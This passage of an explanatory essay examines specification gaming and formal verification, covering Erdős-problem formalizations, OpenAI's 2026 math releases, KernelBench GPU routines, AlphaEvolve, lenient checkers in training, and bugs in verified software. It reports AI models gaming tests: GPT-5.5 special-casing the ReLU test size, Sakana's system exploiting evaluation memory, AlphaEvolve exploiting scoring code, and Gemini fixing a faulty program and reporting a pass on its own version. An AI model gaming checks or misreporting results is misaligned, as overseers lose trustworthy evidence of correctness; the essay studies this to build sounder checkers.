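The CombiBench proof is a clearer case of specification gaming, since it consists entirely of deriving the contradiction, whether or not the model was looking for one. It also provides some of the evidence that the dispute over strong optimization lacked, because it combines a capable search and a sound check with a slightly wrong specification, and the proof relies on that error. The harm was small, because the proof showed people exactly what to fix. Attempts to prove Erdős problems have likewise revealed a missing hypothesis in Problem 56 and a condition on the wrong variable in Problem 480.

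An announcement that a problem has been solved can also obscure which version was solved. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom re-examined the seven Erdős problems behind AlphaProof Nexus's nine results and counted only four as unambiguously resolved. Problems 12 and 138 remain open, because Nexus settled only two of the three parts of Problem 12 and only a variant of Problem 138.

Bloom chose the statements for Epoch AI's test of 68 open conjectures with this in mind. If a problem had several readings, he picked the one that best captured its spirit, which was usually the hardest. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 within the test's budget, and the other four models solved none. Further attempts with a larger budget brought Astra's total to five, including a counterexample to a conjecture Erdős posed in 1931. Careful statements probably prevented some empty successes, but the low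 scores don't show how many, because Bloom also selected especially difficult problems.

### OpenAI's mathematical releases in 2026

On May 20, 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI sent the proof privately to independent mathematicians, who checked it, and nine researchers signed a 19-page companion paper.

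On August 1, OpenAI published ten more results, each with a Lean proof. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), a company blog post, reports that the document ran to 249 pages and came with a file listing twelve main theorems, the location of each and the axioms it used. The main Lean files contained no `sorry` or `native_decide` and added no axioms. The accompanying file gave the review status as "agent-reviewed", which suggests that AI agents had reviewed the work but independent mathematicians had not.

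Adamczewski and Bloom have since given some support to two of the August results. They treat Problems 146 and 183 as solved, and describe these results, along with the unit distance result, as a watershed for AI in mathematics. Bloom is well placed to judge whether the results answer Erdős's questions. Another result was a counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture, which concerns algebras built from groups. While preparing the release, OpenAI learned that Shuoxing Zhou had independently found a counterexample, partly with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. Zhou's counterexample makes it more likely that the conjecture is false, but it does not confirm that OpenAI's formal statement expresses the conjecture correctly.

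OpenAI's October release was far larger. *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1* (Kang and Kim, 2026) reports that an unreleased model had worked on roughly 4,000 problems. Press reports counted 722 manuscripts, while the README gave 719 on October 9. Many come with Lean proofs, but the README warns that some results are not formalized and that some of those could have issues. The catalog of formalizations gives its review status as "unchecked". Lean may have ruled out errors in the formalized proofs, but readers had no assurance at release that the theorems matched their descriptions.

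One of the October results is that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part greater than 7/8. Kang and Kim note that it was one of two results produced outside the standard procedure. The Riemann hypothesis implies this result, so if the proof that Alpöge announced in November is valid, the result is true, though that would not show that OpenAI's proof of it was correct.

### How much is left to read

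For the August release, a reader who trusts Lean can check twelve formal statements instead of 249 pages. Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, describes this as a division of labor in which the machine checks the answer and a person checks the question. This can spare the reader an enormous amount of checking, as with the 17 million lines of the Riemann proof, but how much depends on the number of definitions the statement relies on.

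Statements in number theory and combinatorics often depend on few definitions. Problem 183, for example, concerns the smallest number of points such that coloring the lines between them with k colors always produces a triangle of a single color. A reader can check a formal version of this problem in minutes. But Connes's conjecture involves a technical property of infinite groups and the algebras built from them. Each of these concepts rests on others, and a mistake at any level could change the theorem.

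Some conjectures need definitions that Lean's library, Mathlib, lacks. In November 2025, Buzzard gave the example of the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, which states that two quantities attached to an elliptic curve are equal. Mathlib defined elliptic curves over the rational numbers but neither of the quantities. Anyone claiming a Lean proof would have had to supply both definitions, and readers would have had to check them.

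Even collections of simpler problems need supporting code. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes the library that supplied 50 of the statements in Epoch's test. Joseph Myers pointed out in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, a discussion started by Rute (2025), that this library had more than 4,000 lines of supporting Lean code that was not yet in Mathlib. The developers are moving such definitions into Mathlib, where more people will use them and are more likely to notice mistakes.

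People can check a definition by proving facts about it as well as by reading it. Myers noted that they need to prove enough basic facts about a new definition to be confident that it means what they intended. They can also prove it equivalent to an established one. For example, ProofNet originally included its own definition of a "perfect set", a type of set used in analysis, because Mathlib did not have one. A later version uses the definition that Mathlib has since added. Mathematicians treat the two definitions as interchangeable, but in Lean somebody has to prove that they are equivalent, and the proof would also confirm that the original definition was right.

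Timothy Chow, another participant in the discussion, distinguished well-known conjectures from lemmas in new papers. Experts can agree on a formal version of a famous conjecture before anyone claims to have proved it. Comparator can then confirm that a submitted theorem and every definition it depends on are identical to those in the agreed version. A lemma in a new paper may have no agreed version, so the referee has to compare the Lean code with the author's text. Chow thought this would be very hard for the average referee, even if the author was honest and helpful.

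### How reliably can a model check a translation?

Autoformalization adds to this work because a model can write thousands of formal statements, far more than experts can read. Bloom reviewed the 18 machine-translated statements in Epoch's test, but reviewing the millions used in training the same way would not be practical.

Language models can do some of the checking, but the available results are poor. Ammanamanchi and colleagues gave three models 92 problems with their Lean versions and asked about six kinds of error in each, or 552 judgments per model. The models found 80% to 91% of the errors, and only 20% to 30% of their warnings were correct, depending on the model and its settings. They were best at detecting wrong definitions and worst at detecting logical structure that misrepresented the problem.

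These figures may understate how useful the models are for choosing which statements an expert should read. If a model warned about a faulty statement but named the wrong kind of error, the warning counted as wrong, although an expert following it up might have found the real mistake. The models tested, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, are also well behind the best available in late 2026. Still, a statement that passes such a review may be wrong, since even the most thorough model tested missed about one error in eleven.

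Lean can automatically declare variables that a file uses but never introduces. If a model mistypes a variable's name, Lean may treat the typo as a new variable and accept the file. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend turning this feature off so that such typos cause errors.

Another risk in translating software into Lean is that the model may fix the program's bugs as it translates. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* describes asking an early version of Gemini to write a test for a deliberately faulty sorting program. Gemini rewrote the program correctly, ran the test on its own version and reported a pass. If a translation into Lean fixed a bug in this way, a proof about the translation would be valid, but the original program would still have the bug.

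One commenter on that post writes the main theorem statements with as little AI help as possible. The commenter expects to make mistakes but hopes they will be random, whereas a model that writes both the statement and the proof could produce a statement that makes the proof easier.

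## What the same search does when the check is only a test or a measurement

If the checker is sound, a search can exploit only flaws in the specification. Many searches have no sound checker, so they run each candidate on some inputs, check that the results match the expected ones within a tolerance, and time it. Language models that write GPU routines, small programs run on a graphics processor, are checked this way. Their task is close to STOKE's, since an existing program defines the right output.

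### GPU routines that passed their tests

In February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models and evolutionary search to write routines for NVIDIA's processors. Sakana claimed speed-ups of 10 to 100 times over PyTorch, a widely used library for neural networks. Within days, outside programmers found that some of the routines did not work, and one tester measured a slowdown where Sakana had claimed a large speed-up. Sakana then acknowledged that its system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code, which let some routines avoid the correctness check. Such exploits are possible because a GPU program may be given memory that another program has just released. If that memory still holds the correct answer from the reference program, a routine can return it without computing anything.

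In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for less obvious problems. They gave seven language models the 250 tasks in KernelBench, a standard benchmark for GPU routines, and kept the fastest correct routine out of five attempts at each. They measured speed-up as PyTorch's running time divided by the routine's. Under the usual rules, the best model, GPT-5.5, averaged a speed-up of 1.43. After the team corrected the timing comparison and the tests, it averaged 0.88, so its routines took about 14% longer than PyTorch. With these corrections, no model averaged above 1 at any of the benchmark's three difficulty levels.

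The timing correction concerned TF32, a mode in which NVIDIA's processors multiply matrices much faster by rounding the inputs to fewer digits. KernelBench timed PyTorch with TF32 off, so a routine that only called NVIDIA's own library with TF32 on seemed much faster than PyTorch. Users could already get the same speed from PyTorch by turning TF32 on with one line of code.

The tests were also too narrow. KernelBench drew its inputs from between 0 and 1, so they were never negative. One task was ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged. GPT-5.5's routine checked whether the input had 4,096 rows and 393,216 columns, the size used in the test. If so, it returned the input unchanged, and otherwise it computed ReLU. It scored a 374-fold speed-up. A test on these inputs compares 1.6 billion numbers and finds no error, and comparing a billion more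 from the same range would not reveal one.

Zhang and colleagues call this deliberate. The model's prompt included the code that generates the test inputs, which gave their size and range. Writing a routine for one size is normal because it lets the compiler produce faster code. But the ReLU routine never checks that the numbers are positive, so it can give wrong answers even on data of the right size.

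The new tests run each routine on the original inputs, then on those inputs multiplied by 3, by 0.01 and by −1. In 14% of the tasks, at least one model had a routine that passed the usual test but failed a new one. For single operations, the new tests lowered GPT-5.5's average from 1.37 to 1.17, and fairer timing lowered it to 0.90. For chains of operations, fairer timing alone lowered it from 1.67 to 0.88, and the new tests lowered it by only another 0.03. Most of the overall drop therefore came from correcting a slow baseline rather than from wrong programs. The models can also produce real improvements, as in a 16-bit number format that uses the fast circuits by default, where GPT-5.5 averaged 1.63 on the chains.

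Three tasks had a different flaw, because their correct output is always zero. One finds the largest number in each row, then subtracts the average of that single number, which is the number itself. GPT-5.5 detected this in all three and wrote routines that return zeros, for speed-ups of 71, 34 and 235. These routines are correct on every input, so even a sound equivalence checker would accept them. Zhang and colleagues removed the three tasks from the benchmark.

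### The gaming that remained

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 then reviewed the code of 453 routines that had passed every test and still beat PyTorch, and both flagged the same six. Zhang and colleagues cleared two, which only set a loop to a fixed length that suited the task's size, and counted the other four as gaming.

That count of four, or 0.9%, leaves out eight other wrong programs that only Claude flagged. The paper describes them as incorrect algebra whose results happened to fall within the tolerance, so the tests accepted them. The errors may have been unintentional.

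The four differ a lot. The clearest error is in a routine by Kimi K2.6 that averages a penalty over a large table of predictions. It should multiply each prediction by the target for its column, but it uses the target for its row. With random predictions, the correct and incorrect averages typically differ by only about 0.00001. Multiplying the inputs by −1 doesn't expose the error, because it flips the signs of both predictions and targets and leaves their products unchanged. The error shows up when predictions depend on their column, as useful ones would. Suppose two rows both contain 0.9 and 0.1, and the targets are 1 and −1. The penalty is 1 minus the product, or zero if that is negative. The correct average is 0.6, but the routine returns 1.0.

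Another of the four hardly seems wrong. It multiplies the numbers in a row one after another, records each running product, and stops when the product reaches zero, leaving the zeros it had already written in the rest of the row. This output is right unless a later entry is infinite or "not a number", because zero times any ordinary number is zero. With large inputs the product would not reach zero and the routine would keep multiplying, although Zhang and colleagues write that such inputs would break it. Its speed does depend on the test inputs. These are random numbers between 0 and 1, and their product becomes too small for the computer to represent after about 150 of the 32,768 entries, so the routine skips nearly all the work and runs 4.3 times as fast as PyTorch.

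One of the other two replaces a calculated scale factor with a constant that the factor nearly always equals, and the other replaces random starting values with zeros. When the team removed the test inputs from the prompts for these four tasks, the models wrote new routines without the shortcuts.

### Why floating-point programs are hard to check exactly

An equivalence checker could easily reject the ReLU shortcut, but exact equivalence is usually the wrong specification for GPU routines. They calculate with floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. Near 100 million, neighboring 32-bit floating-point numbers are 8 apart, so 100,000,000 + 1 rounds back to 100,000,000. Subtracting 100,000,000 then leaves 0, whereas subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. Fast GPU routines add many numbers in parallel, which changes the order of the additions, so a checker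 that required identical results would reject most of them. Floating-point formulas are also hard for solvers because every operation includes a rounding step.

The usual specification allows some error instead. If T is the original program, R is the new one and τ is the tolerance, then R must satisfy

|R(x) − T(x)| ≤ τ for every input x

In practice, the tolerance often grows with the size of T(x). KernelBench's default for τ was 0.0001, but Zhang and colleagues used 0.001 because long sums can differ by more than the default even when the code is correct. When τ was tightened to 0.0001, GPT-5.5's share of correct single-operation tasks fell from 99% to 83%. Its average speed-up rose from 0.90 to 1.25 because the tasks that no longer passed were mostly slow ones. Neither limit would catch the routine that confused rows with columns.

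Rounding can also make a program give wrong results when its algebra is right. GPT-5.5 wrote a routine that calculates a variance as the average of the squares minus the square of the average. For 10,000 and 10,001, the variance is 0.25, but in 32-bit arithmetic both terms round to 100,010,000, so the answer is 0. The routine's error was below 0.0001 on the standard inputs and reached 0.236 on inputs three times as large.

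Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken dealt with this problem in 2014, in a floating-point version of STOKE. The user chooses how much error to allow, measured in units in the last place (the gap between one floating-point number and the next). The correctness term is zero for any candidate whose test results stay within that limit, so the search can trade accuracy for speed. It found reduced-precision versions of functions in Intel's numerical library that ran up to six times as fast.

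Formal tools could not prove an error bound for most of these programs, so the researchers searched for the worst case. This second search keeps the two programs fixed and changes the input at random, using the Metropolis rule to favor inputs on which the results differ more. The worst error is at least as large as the largest difference the search finds. With unlimited time the search would find the true maximum, but there is no way to tell how close a finite run has come. It works well when the error grows gradually toward its peak. It can miss an isolated bad input, like −2,147,483,648 in the program that tested for negative numbers, because the errors on nearby inputs don't guide the search toward it.

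### Mirage's random tests

Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2024) found a way to make random tests much more reliable for some programs. Their superoptimizer, *Mirage*, works on tensor programs, the calculations on large arrays of numbers that neural networks use. It tests candidates on whole numbers that wrap round at a prime p. This arithmetic has no rounding, so the order of additions doesn't matter, and it allows exact division by anything except zero.

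Wrong programs also rarely pass by luck when they compute modulo a large prime p. If two programs compute different polynomials of degree at most d, they give the same result on a random input with probability at most d/p. For example, x² and 2x agree only when x is 0 or 2. If p is 1,000,000,007, one random test wrongly accepts squaring as doubling about twice in a billion tries. Two independent tests reduce this to about four in a billion billion. With eight-bit arithmetic, one random test makes the same mistake about once in 64 tries.

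Wu and colleagues extend the result to a class of programs that includes matrix multiplication, division and a limited use of exponentials. The bound applies to every wrong program in the class, provided the checker draws its inputs after the search has fixed the program, so the search cannot prepare for them as GPT-5.5 did for the ReLU test. The checker isn't strictly sound, because it can still accept a wrong program, but extra tests can make the probability of that small enough for even a very long search.

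The guarantee covers the formulas that the programs compute, not their rounding errors. The faulty variance formula is algebraically correct, so a check of this kind would accept it. Such a check also can't handle ReLU directly, because numbers that wrap around are neither positive nor negative.

Mirage splits a large program into parts that belong to the class and searches exhaustively for faster versions of each. The programs it produced ran 1.1 to 2.9 times as fast as existing systems. In one case, it combined a normalization step with the matrix multiplication that followed, so the GPU no longer had to store the intermediate results in its slower main memory. The combined routine was 1.9 times as fast as existing hand-written ones on one NVIDIA processor and 1.6 times as fast on another.

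### AlphaEvolve and inexact scoring code

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses a language model to rewrite programs and keeps the versions that score well. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues applied it to 67 mathematical problems. In most of these, the task is to find an object, such as a function or a set of points, that makes some quantity as large or small as possible. For most of the 67 problems AlphaEvolve matched the best known result, and for several it found a better one.

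They also report a "cheating phenomenon", in which the search exploited flaws in the scoring code. In one case, the code checked a condition only at separate points, although it had to hold everywhere. Suppose a function must never be negative between 0 and 1, and the code checks it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. The function cos(20πx) would pass because it equals 1 at every one of those points, even though it equals −1 halfway between them. In other experiments, the search exploited unreliable answers from cheap language models.

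A finer grid would reject this function, but another function could still dip below zero between the new points. A sound check also needs a limit on how quickly the function can change. If its slope never exceeds L in absolute value and the points are a distance h apart, no value between them can be more than Lh/2 below the value at the nearest checked point. So if every checked value is at least Lh/2, the function can't drop below zero between the points.

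Terence Tao, one of the paper's four authors, gave another example on his blog in November 2025. The task was to find a polygon in which every corner has four other corners at exactly the same distance from it. The first version of the scoring code treated distances as equal if they differed by a very small amount, so AlphaEvolve put many of the corners in almost the same place. Two tight clusters of four points would pass such a check, because every point in one cluster is at nearly the same distance from all four in the other. Tao recommended exact arithmetic, which detects any difference between distances, or interval arithmetic, which calculates a range certain to contain the true value. He recommended scoring uncertain cases by the worst value in that range.

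But exact conditions give the search little guidance. Georgiev and colleagues sometimes got better results with a score that changed smoothly. For example, in a problem about cylinders that must all touch one another, a score based on distances worked better than a count of how many touched. According to *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), AlphaEvolve tends to stall or exploit loopholes when it lacks a smooth score. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) also describes apparently perfect scores that came from weak tests or scoring defects.

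STOKE avoids this conflict by using an approximate score to guide the search and an exact check to decide what to accept. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) does the same. The work needed to multiply two n × n matrices grows roughly as n^ω, and the aim is to prove an upper bound on the exponent ω. AlphaEvolve rewrites an optimization program that takes about five hours to run and uses ordinary floating-point arithmetic. A separate program then converts the best solution to fractions, recalculates everything exactly, and replaces each logarithm with a fraction rounded in the safe direction. Even if a rounding error misleads the search, it can't make the final bound wrong.

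In one case, Georgiev and colleagues followed the search with a formal proof. AlphaEvolve found a construction that seemed to work for many prime numbers, another AI system wrote a general proof, and AlphaProof translated that proof into Lean. The proof for a four-dimensional version of the problem was too difficult for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians had to check it by hand.

### Training against a checker with a known error

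Usually nobody can measure the true objective, so anecdotes about exploited scores don't show how much harm a faulty checker does. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task where the true objective can be measured. It uses policies, which are lists of rules that allow or block an action based on ten features, such as the user's role and the tool involved. The features have only 124,416 combinations, so a computer can work out a policy's decision for every one.

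A language model has to explain a decision by naming the features responsible. A set of features is sufficient if their values guarantee the decision whatever values the other features take, and a sufficient set is minimal if removing any feature would break that guarantee. The exact checker finds every minimal sufficient set. It then computes precision P, the share of named features that belong to at least one of these sets, and recall R, the largest share of any one set that the explanation includes. The score is 2PR/(P + R), minus penalties for length and for stating the wrong decision.

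The team trained small models, mostly with four billion parameters, using either the exact checker or a weaker one. Every model in the main experiment started with an exact score of 0.731. The table shows how often each checker rated the worse of two explanations higher (ties count as half) and the models' exact scores after training. Where there are two scores, the team ran the training twice.

| Checker used in training | Wrong preferences | Exact score after training |
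|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0% | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Policy with one rule missing | 2–4% | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Cannot tell some similar features apart | 3% | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Language model as judge | 9% | 0.865 |
| Misreads each feature 5% of the time | 4% | 0.821 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 14% | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Checks recall but not precision | 13% | 0.692 |
| Checks only whether the named set is sufficient | 21% | 0.667, 0.639 |
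| Checks only the decision | 50% | 0.714 |

(The judge's 9% comes from a separate set of test explanations.)

Specification gaming is clearest with the sufficiency checker. At the end, it gave the first model a score of 0.940, while the exact score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. The model had learned to name too many features. In one explanation, it named eight when only three mattered. The exact score before penalties was about 0.55 (precision 3/8, recall 1), but the explanation passed the weaker checker because the set was sufficient. The checker that ignored precision led to the same behavior.

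When the checker graded only the decision, the model soon scored perfectly, and 137 of 150 training steps gave it nothing to learn from. Deleting the most important rule changed 10% of a policy's decisions, but training with a rule missing did no measurable harm, because the checker still ranked most explanations correctly. A checker's error rate therefore matters less than whether its errors reward behavior the model can learn.

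Arunkumar and colleagues tried to turn this into a formula. They estimated the damage (the loss in exact score compared with exact training) as β × s × u, where s is the rate of wrong preferences and u is the share of training steps from which the model could learn. The coefficient β was 1.81 for checkers that scored explanations too generously and 0.77 for those that scored them too harshly. When the team repeated the experiment with different software and models, generous checkers again did more damage, but β was much smaller for both types.

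The measured damage from the sufficiency checker was positive in all ten repeat runs and clearly distinguishable from chance in seven. It ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, and the team could not explain why it was lower than the original 0.218. The experiment is convincing evidence that training can exploit a lenient checker, but it doesn't reliably indicate how much harm to expect in a larger model.

The paper contrasts its weak checkers with those in mathematics and programming, which it calls exact. That description is too generous to programming, as the GPU tests show. The paper itself cites a finding that 28.5% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a well-known programming benchmark, accept an incorrect solution.

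### Proving correctness and measuring speed

A checker can prove that a superoptimizer's program is correct, but the search can only estimate the program's speed, as STOKE does, or time it, as AlphaDev does. If the search exploits flaws in the speed measurement, a sound checker limits the harm, because the program returned is still correct, though no faster than the original.

The optimizer's curse alone can make a program seem faster than it is. If a search times 100 equally fast programs and each measurement is typically off by 1%, the best of the 100 will seem about 2.5% faster than it really is. Timing the winner again removes this bias, and the user can keep the original if the new program turns out to be no faster.

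Repeating the measurement doesn't help if the method is wrong. The routine that stops multiplying at zero would be 4.3 times as fast every time on the benchmark's inputs, but it might be no faster on a user's data. A badly placed timer can also stop too early. A GPU program can continue before a calculation it started has finished, so the timer may record only how long the calculation took to start. Zhang and colleagues mention a published catalog of model-written exploits that includes attacks on timing.

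Even an honest measurement applies only to the conditions in which it was made. For one chain of operations, GPT-5.5 used the same strategy in 32-bit and 16-bit number formats, combining several steps into one routine. With TF32 on, the 32-bit routine ran at about a fifth of PyTorch's speed, while the 16-bit routine ran 1.7 times as fast as PyTorch. Measuring speed also leaves out memory use, and 28% of GPT-5.5's correct routines needed more memory than PyTorch.

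## Verified software in use: what the specification left out

People have also proved whole programs correct, including compilers and databases. These proofs rely on assumptions about how networks, disks and processors behave, and they usually don't cover all of the code. Two older studies looked for the bugs that remained.

### Random tests of a verified compiler

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues tested 11 compilers with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. Each program ends by printing a checksum of its variables. The team compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared the checksums. If one compiler's checksum differed from the rest, that compiler was probably wrong.

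Comparing the compilers' outputs does not require knowing the correct answer in advance. But compilers may legitimately disagree on programs with undefined behavior, so Csmith has to avoid all 191 kinds in C. The majority vote would also fail if most of the compilers made the same mistake. Lean's proof kernels have had bugs in common, but Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong answer.

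"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" reports more than 325 bugs from three years of testing. All 11 compilers tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. One was CompCert, whose optimizations come with machine-checked proofs. It miscompiled a function that returns the value of `-1 <= (1 && x)`. The part in brackets is 0 or 1, so the comparison is true and the function should return 1. CompCert's version returned 0, as it would if the comparison treated −1 as the unsigned number 4,294,967,295.

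This bug and five like it were in CompCert's unproved front end, which prepares the C program for the proved part. The proved part could then correctly translate a program that the front end had already made wrong. CompCert's main developer responded by extending the proofs to cover these conversions between number types.

Two other bugs came from CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor. One instruction has room for only a 16-bit number, so it cannot hold −44,432, but the model had no such limit. The developers had relied on the assembler, the program that turns instructions into binary code, to reject numbers that did not fit. The assembler did reject them, so the mistake caused an error message rather than a faulty program.

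Csmith found bugs in the optimization stages of every other compiler it tested, but none in CompCert's. By early 2011, after about six CPU-years of testing, it could not make the development version of CompCert produce wrong code. That is strong evidence for the proofs, although Csmith did not generate floating-point arithmetic, strings or recursion.

### Three verified distributed systems

A distributed system runs on several computers, which must keep their data consistent even when messages go missing or a machine crashes. For *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs. They read the code and simulated network and disk faults.

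"An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems" found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the layer that connects the verified code to the network, the disk and the rest of the computer, two were in specifications, and three were in the tools that ran the checks. None was in the protocols, the rules that keep the computers' data consistent.

Most of the bugs in the connecting layer came from wrong assumptions about the outside world. Verdi's server relied on one network read returning a client's whole request, so it crashed when a request arrived in pieces. Verdi also erased its old backup before it had safely written the new one, so a crash between the two steps lost data. Another crash occurred in code generated from a proved Coq function that called itself once for every missing log entry. When one machine fell more than 500,000 requests behind, the function ran out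 of stack memory, a limit the proof did not cover.

The worst tool bug could make IronFleet's checks pass for any program, even one that asserted that false was true. IronFleet uses Dafny, a programming language whose checker relies on an SMT solver. If the solver crashed, Dafny printed its usual summary and then a message about the crash. The program that ran the checks stopped reading after the summary, found no errors and built the software. The solver did crash in practice, because IronFleet's download included incompatible versions of the solver and its libraries.

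The specification bugs were less visible because the servers worked correctly. Networks sometimes deliver a request twice, and a server that adds 1 to a counter twice for one request gives the wrong total. IronFleet's server discarded duplicates, but its specification did not require this. Fonseca and colleagues turned off this feature by changing seven lines, and the program still passed the check. IronFleet's developers already knew about the omission and did not consider it a bug, because they thought the application could remove duplicates itself.

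To find such omissions, the team wrote a tool that disables parts of a program at random and checks whether the proof still succeeds. If it does, the specification probably doesn't require the disabled part. The tool needed an average of 18 attempts to rediscover the omission starting from one function, and about 8,000 starting from another.

The team also sampled 555 bug reports from four systems without proofs, and 12 of the reports were about protocol bugs. Many of the others were about management tools and storage engines, which the prototypes mostly lacked. Among reports about communication, recovery, logging and protocols, 12 of 58 were about protocol bugs. At that rate, a set of 11 bugs would include no protocol bugs about 8% of the time by chance. The absence of protocol bugs in the prototypes therefore suggests that the proofs helped, but it is not conclusive.

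Fonseca and colleagues attribute the benefit to redundancy. Proved code can break a promised property only if a programmer makes a mistake and the specification or checker has a flaw that lets that mistake through. This coincidence is unlikely when people write the code in good faith, but much more likely in a search for faster programs, which tries many changes and keeps whatever passes. Checking for duplicates takes time, so a search using IronFleet's specification would favor programs without the check.

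### Sorting with a specification that is too weak

Sorting shows how hard it can be to write a specification that rules out every wrong program. If the specification requires only ascending order, as in the earlier example, a program can satisfy it by returning an empty list. The next table adds conditions one at a time and gives a wrong program that satisfies all the conditions so far.

| Condition added | Wrong program that still passes | Output for 3, 1, 2, 1 |
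|---|---|---|
| The output is in ascending order | Return an empty list | (empty) |
| It has the same length as the input | Return only zeros | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Every output item occurs in the input | Repeat the smallest item | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Every input item occurs in the output | Remove repeats, then fill up with the largest item | 1, 2, 3, 3 |

The missing condition is that the output must be a permutation of the input, which means that each value occurs the same number of times in both. The only ascending output that satisfies this is 1, 1, 2, 3. The permutation condition also makes the two conditions about which items occur and the one about length unnecessary.

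One way to test a specification like this is to prove that it allows only one output for each input. It then can't accept both a right output and a wrong one, but it could still describe only the wrong one, for example if its author wrote "descending" instead of "ascending". The specification also leaves out running time. A program that tries every ordering until it finds a sorted one is correct, but 20 different numbers have about 2.4 × 10^18 orderings. At a billion orderings a second, trying them all would take about 77 years.

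### lean-zip and its round-trip theorem

Some specifications should allow more than one output. A compressor can encode the same file in many acceptable ways, so a natural requirement is that decompressing the result returns the original file.

In early 2026 Kim Morrison, who works for the nonprofit that develops Lean, had Claude rewrite the C compression library zlib in Lean. The slides *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026) put the work on the new library, lean-zip, at about two months and 660 sessions with Claude. Leonardo de Moura announced the main theorem in February in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026). In simplified form, it is

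decompress(compress(data, level)) = data

for every compression level and any data smaller than 1 GiB. Claude had chosen the size limit because it was enough to complete the proof. In the version of the theorem in Lean's June 2026 overview, the user can choose the limit.

Two functions that return their input unchanged would satisfy this theorem, because it doesn't require the compressed data to be smaller or to follow zlib's format. lean-zip does compress data, and de Moura reports that it passed zlib's existing tests, which is evidence that it follows the format. The theorem also covers decompression only for data that lean-zip's own compressor produced, so it doesn't cover files an attacker could write that the compressor would never produce.

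De Moura argues that a proof cannot be gamed because it covers every input. He also argues that trying to prove a program correct exposes wrong assumptions, because the proof then fails. This works when the specification requires something the program doesn't do. But if the specification requires too little, the proof becomes easier and the author gets no warning.

In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, Kiran Gopinathan describes testing lean-zip by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of random or malformed inputs. He removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude would not know the code had been verified. Claude then ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours. In 105,823,818 runs, it found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, but it found two bugs in code that the proofs did not cover.

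One bug was in the Lean runtime. To store n bytes, the runtime requests 24 + n bytes of memory, a sum that wraps around to zero at 2^64. If n is 2^64 − 1, the runtime gets only 23 bytes but still lets the program read up to n bytes into them, overwriting whatever is next in memory. A 156-byte ZIP file that listed an enormous size for its contents could trigger this. When Gopinathan wrote his post, the bug affected every version of Lean 4 and a fix was awaiting approval.

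The other bug was in lean-zip's code for reading ZIP archives, which no theorems covered. The code used the uncompressed size stated in the archive without checking it, so a tiny file with a stated size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash. The ordinary `unzip` program avoids this by comparing the stated size with the size of the file. A specification could require the same comparison, but nobody had written such a specification.

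Neither bug contradicts the round-trip theorem. The theorem doesn't cover malformed files, so it can't explain why lean-zip handled them without memory errors. A more likely explanation is that Lean makes it hard for ordinary code to read or write outside an array. The original C library, zlib, shows why this protection is valuable. Its home page, *A Massively Spiffy Yet Delicately Unobtrusive Compression Library*, lists a recent fix for a function that could write up to 8 MB past the end of a 32 KB block of memory.

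### A proved design and an unproved program

In 2026 Category Labs, which develops the Monad blockchain, described a bug that a proof had not ruled out because the proof covered the design and not the code. A blockchain is a shared record of transactions kept by many computers. Monad's computers agree on the order of transactions before running them, using account balances that are three blocks out of date. To make sure people can still pay their fees, Monad normally reserves 10 units of its currency in each account.

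The team spent four person-weeks proving in Rocq that every accepted transaction could pay its fee. Programmers then implemented the reserve check in Monad's C++ software, which runs transactions in parallel using provisional balances and should rerun a transaction if a balance it relied on turns out to be wrong. The new code failed to record that it relied on those balances. One computer on the test network crashed because a transaction could not pay its fee. The team fixed the bug before Monad's public launch and later proved that the C++ function matched the design.

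The theorem about fees was also too weak to guarantee a useful system, since a blockchain that accepted no transactions would satisfy it. An internal review found that Monad was canceling some transactions unnecessarily. According to Category Labs, the team could have avoided this by also proving that Monad cancels a transaction only when a later one might otherwise be unable to pay its fee.

The formal specification was useful even without a proof. Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly failed to find the C++ bug when it had only the code and a written description of the design. Given the Rocq specification, it first produced a wrong argument that the code was correct, then found the bug when the team asked for a counterexample. This was a small trial run by Category Labs itself, but the company also reports that models often spend days trying to prove a false claim and then find a counterexample immediately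 when asked, so it makes sense to ask for one first.

### Language models that write verified code

Proving a program correct used to take far more work than writing it. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) reports that the developers of seL4, the verified core of an operating system, spent about ten times as long on proofs as on design and programming. The post's author wrote a decompressor in Lean for the Zstandard compression format and had several language models prove properties of one of its tables. The models took about 20 minutes, but they also had to change the code that built the table.

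Each row of the table contains a symbol, a number of bits to read and a starting number. The decoder outputs the symbol, reads the bits and adds their value to the starting number to find the next row. The models proved four things:

- The table has the right number of rows.
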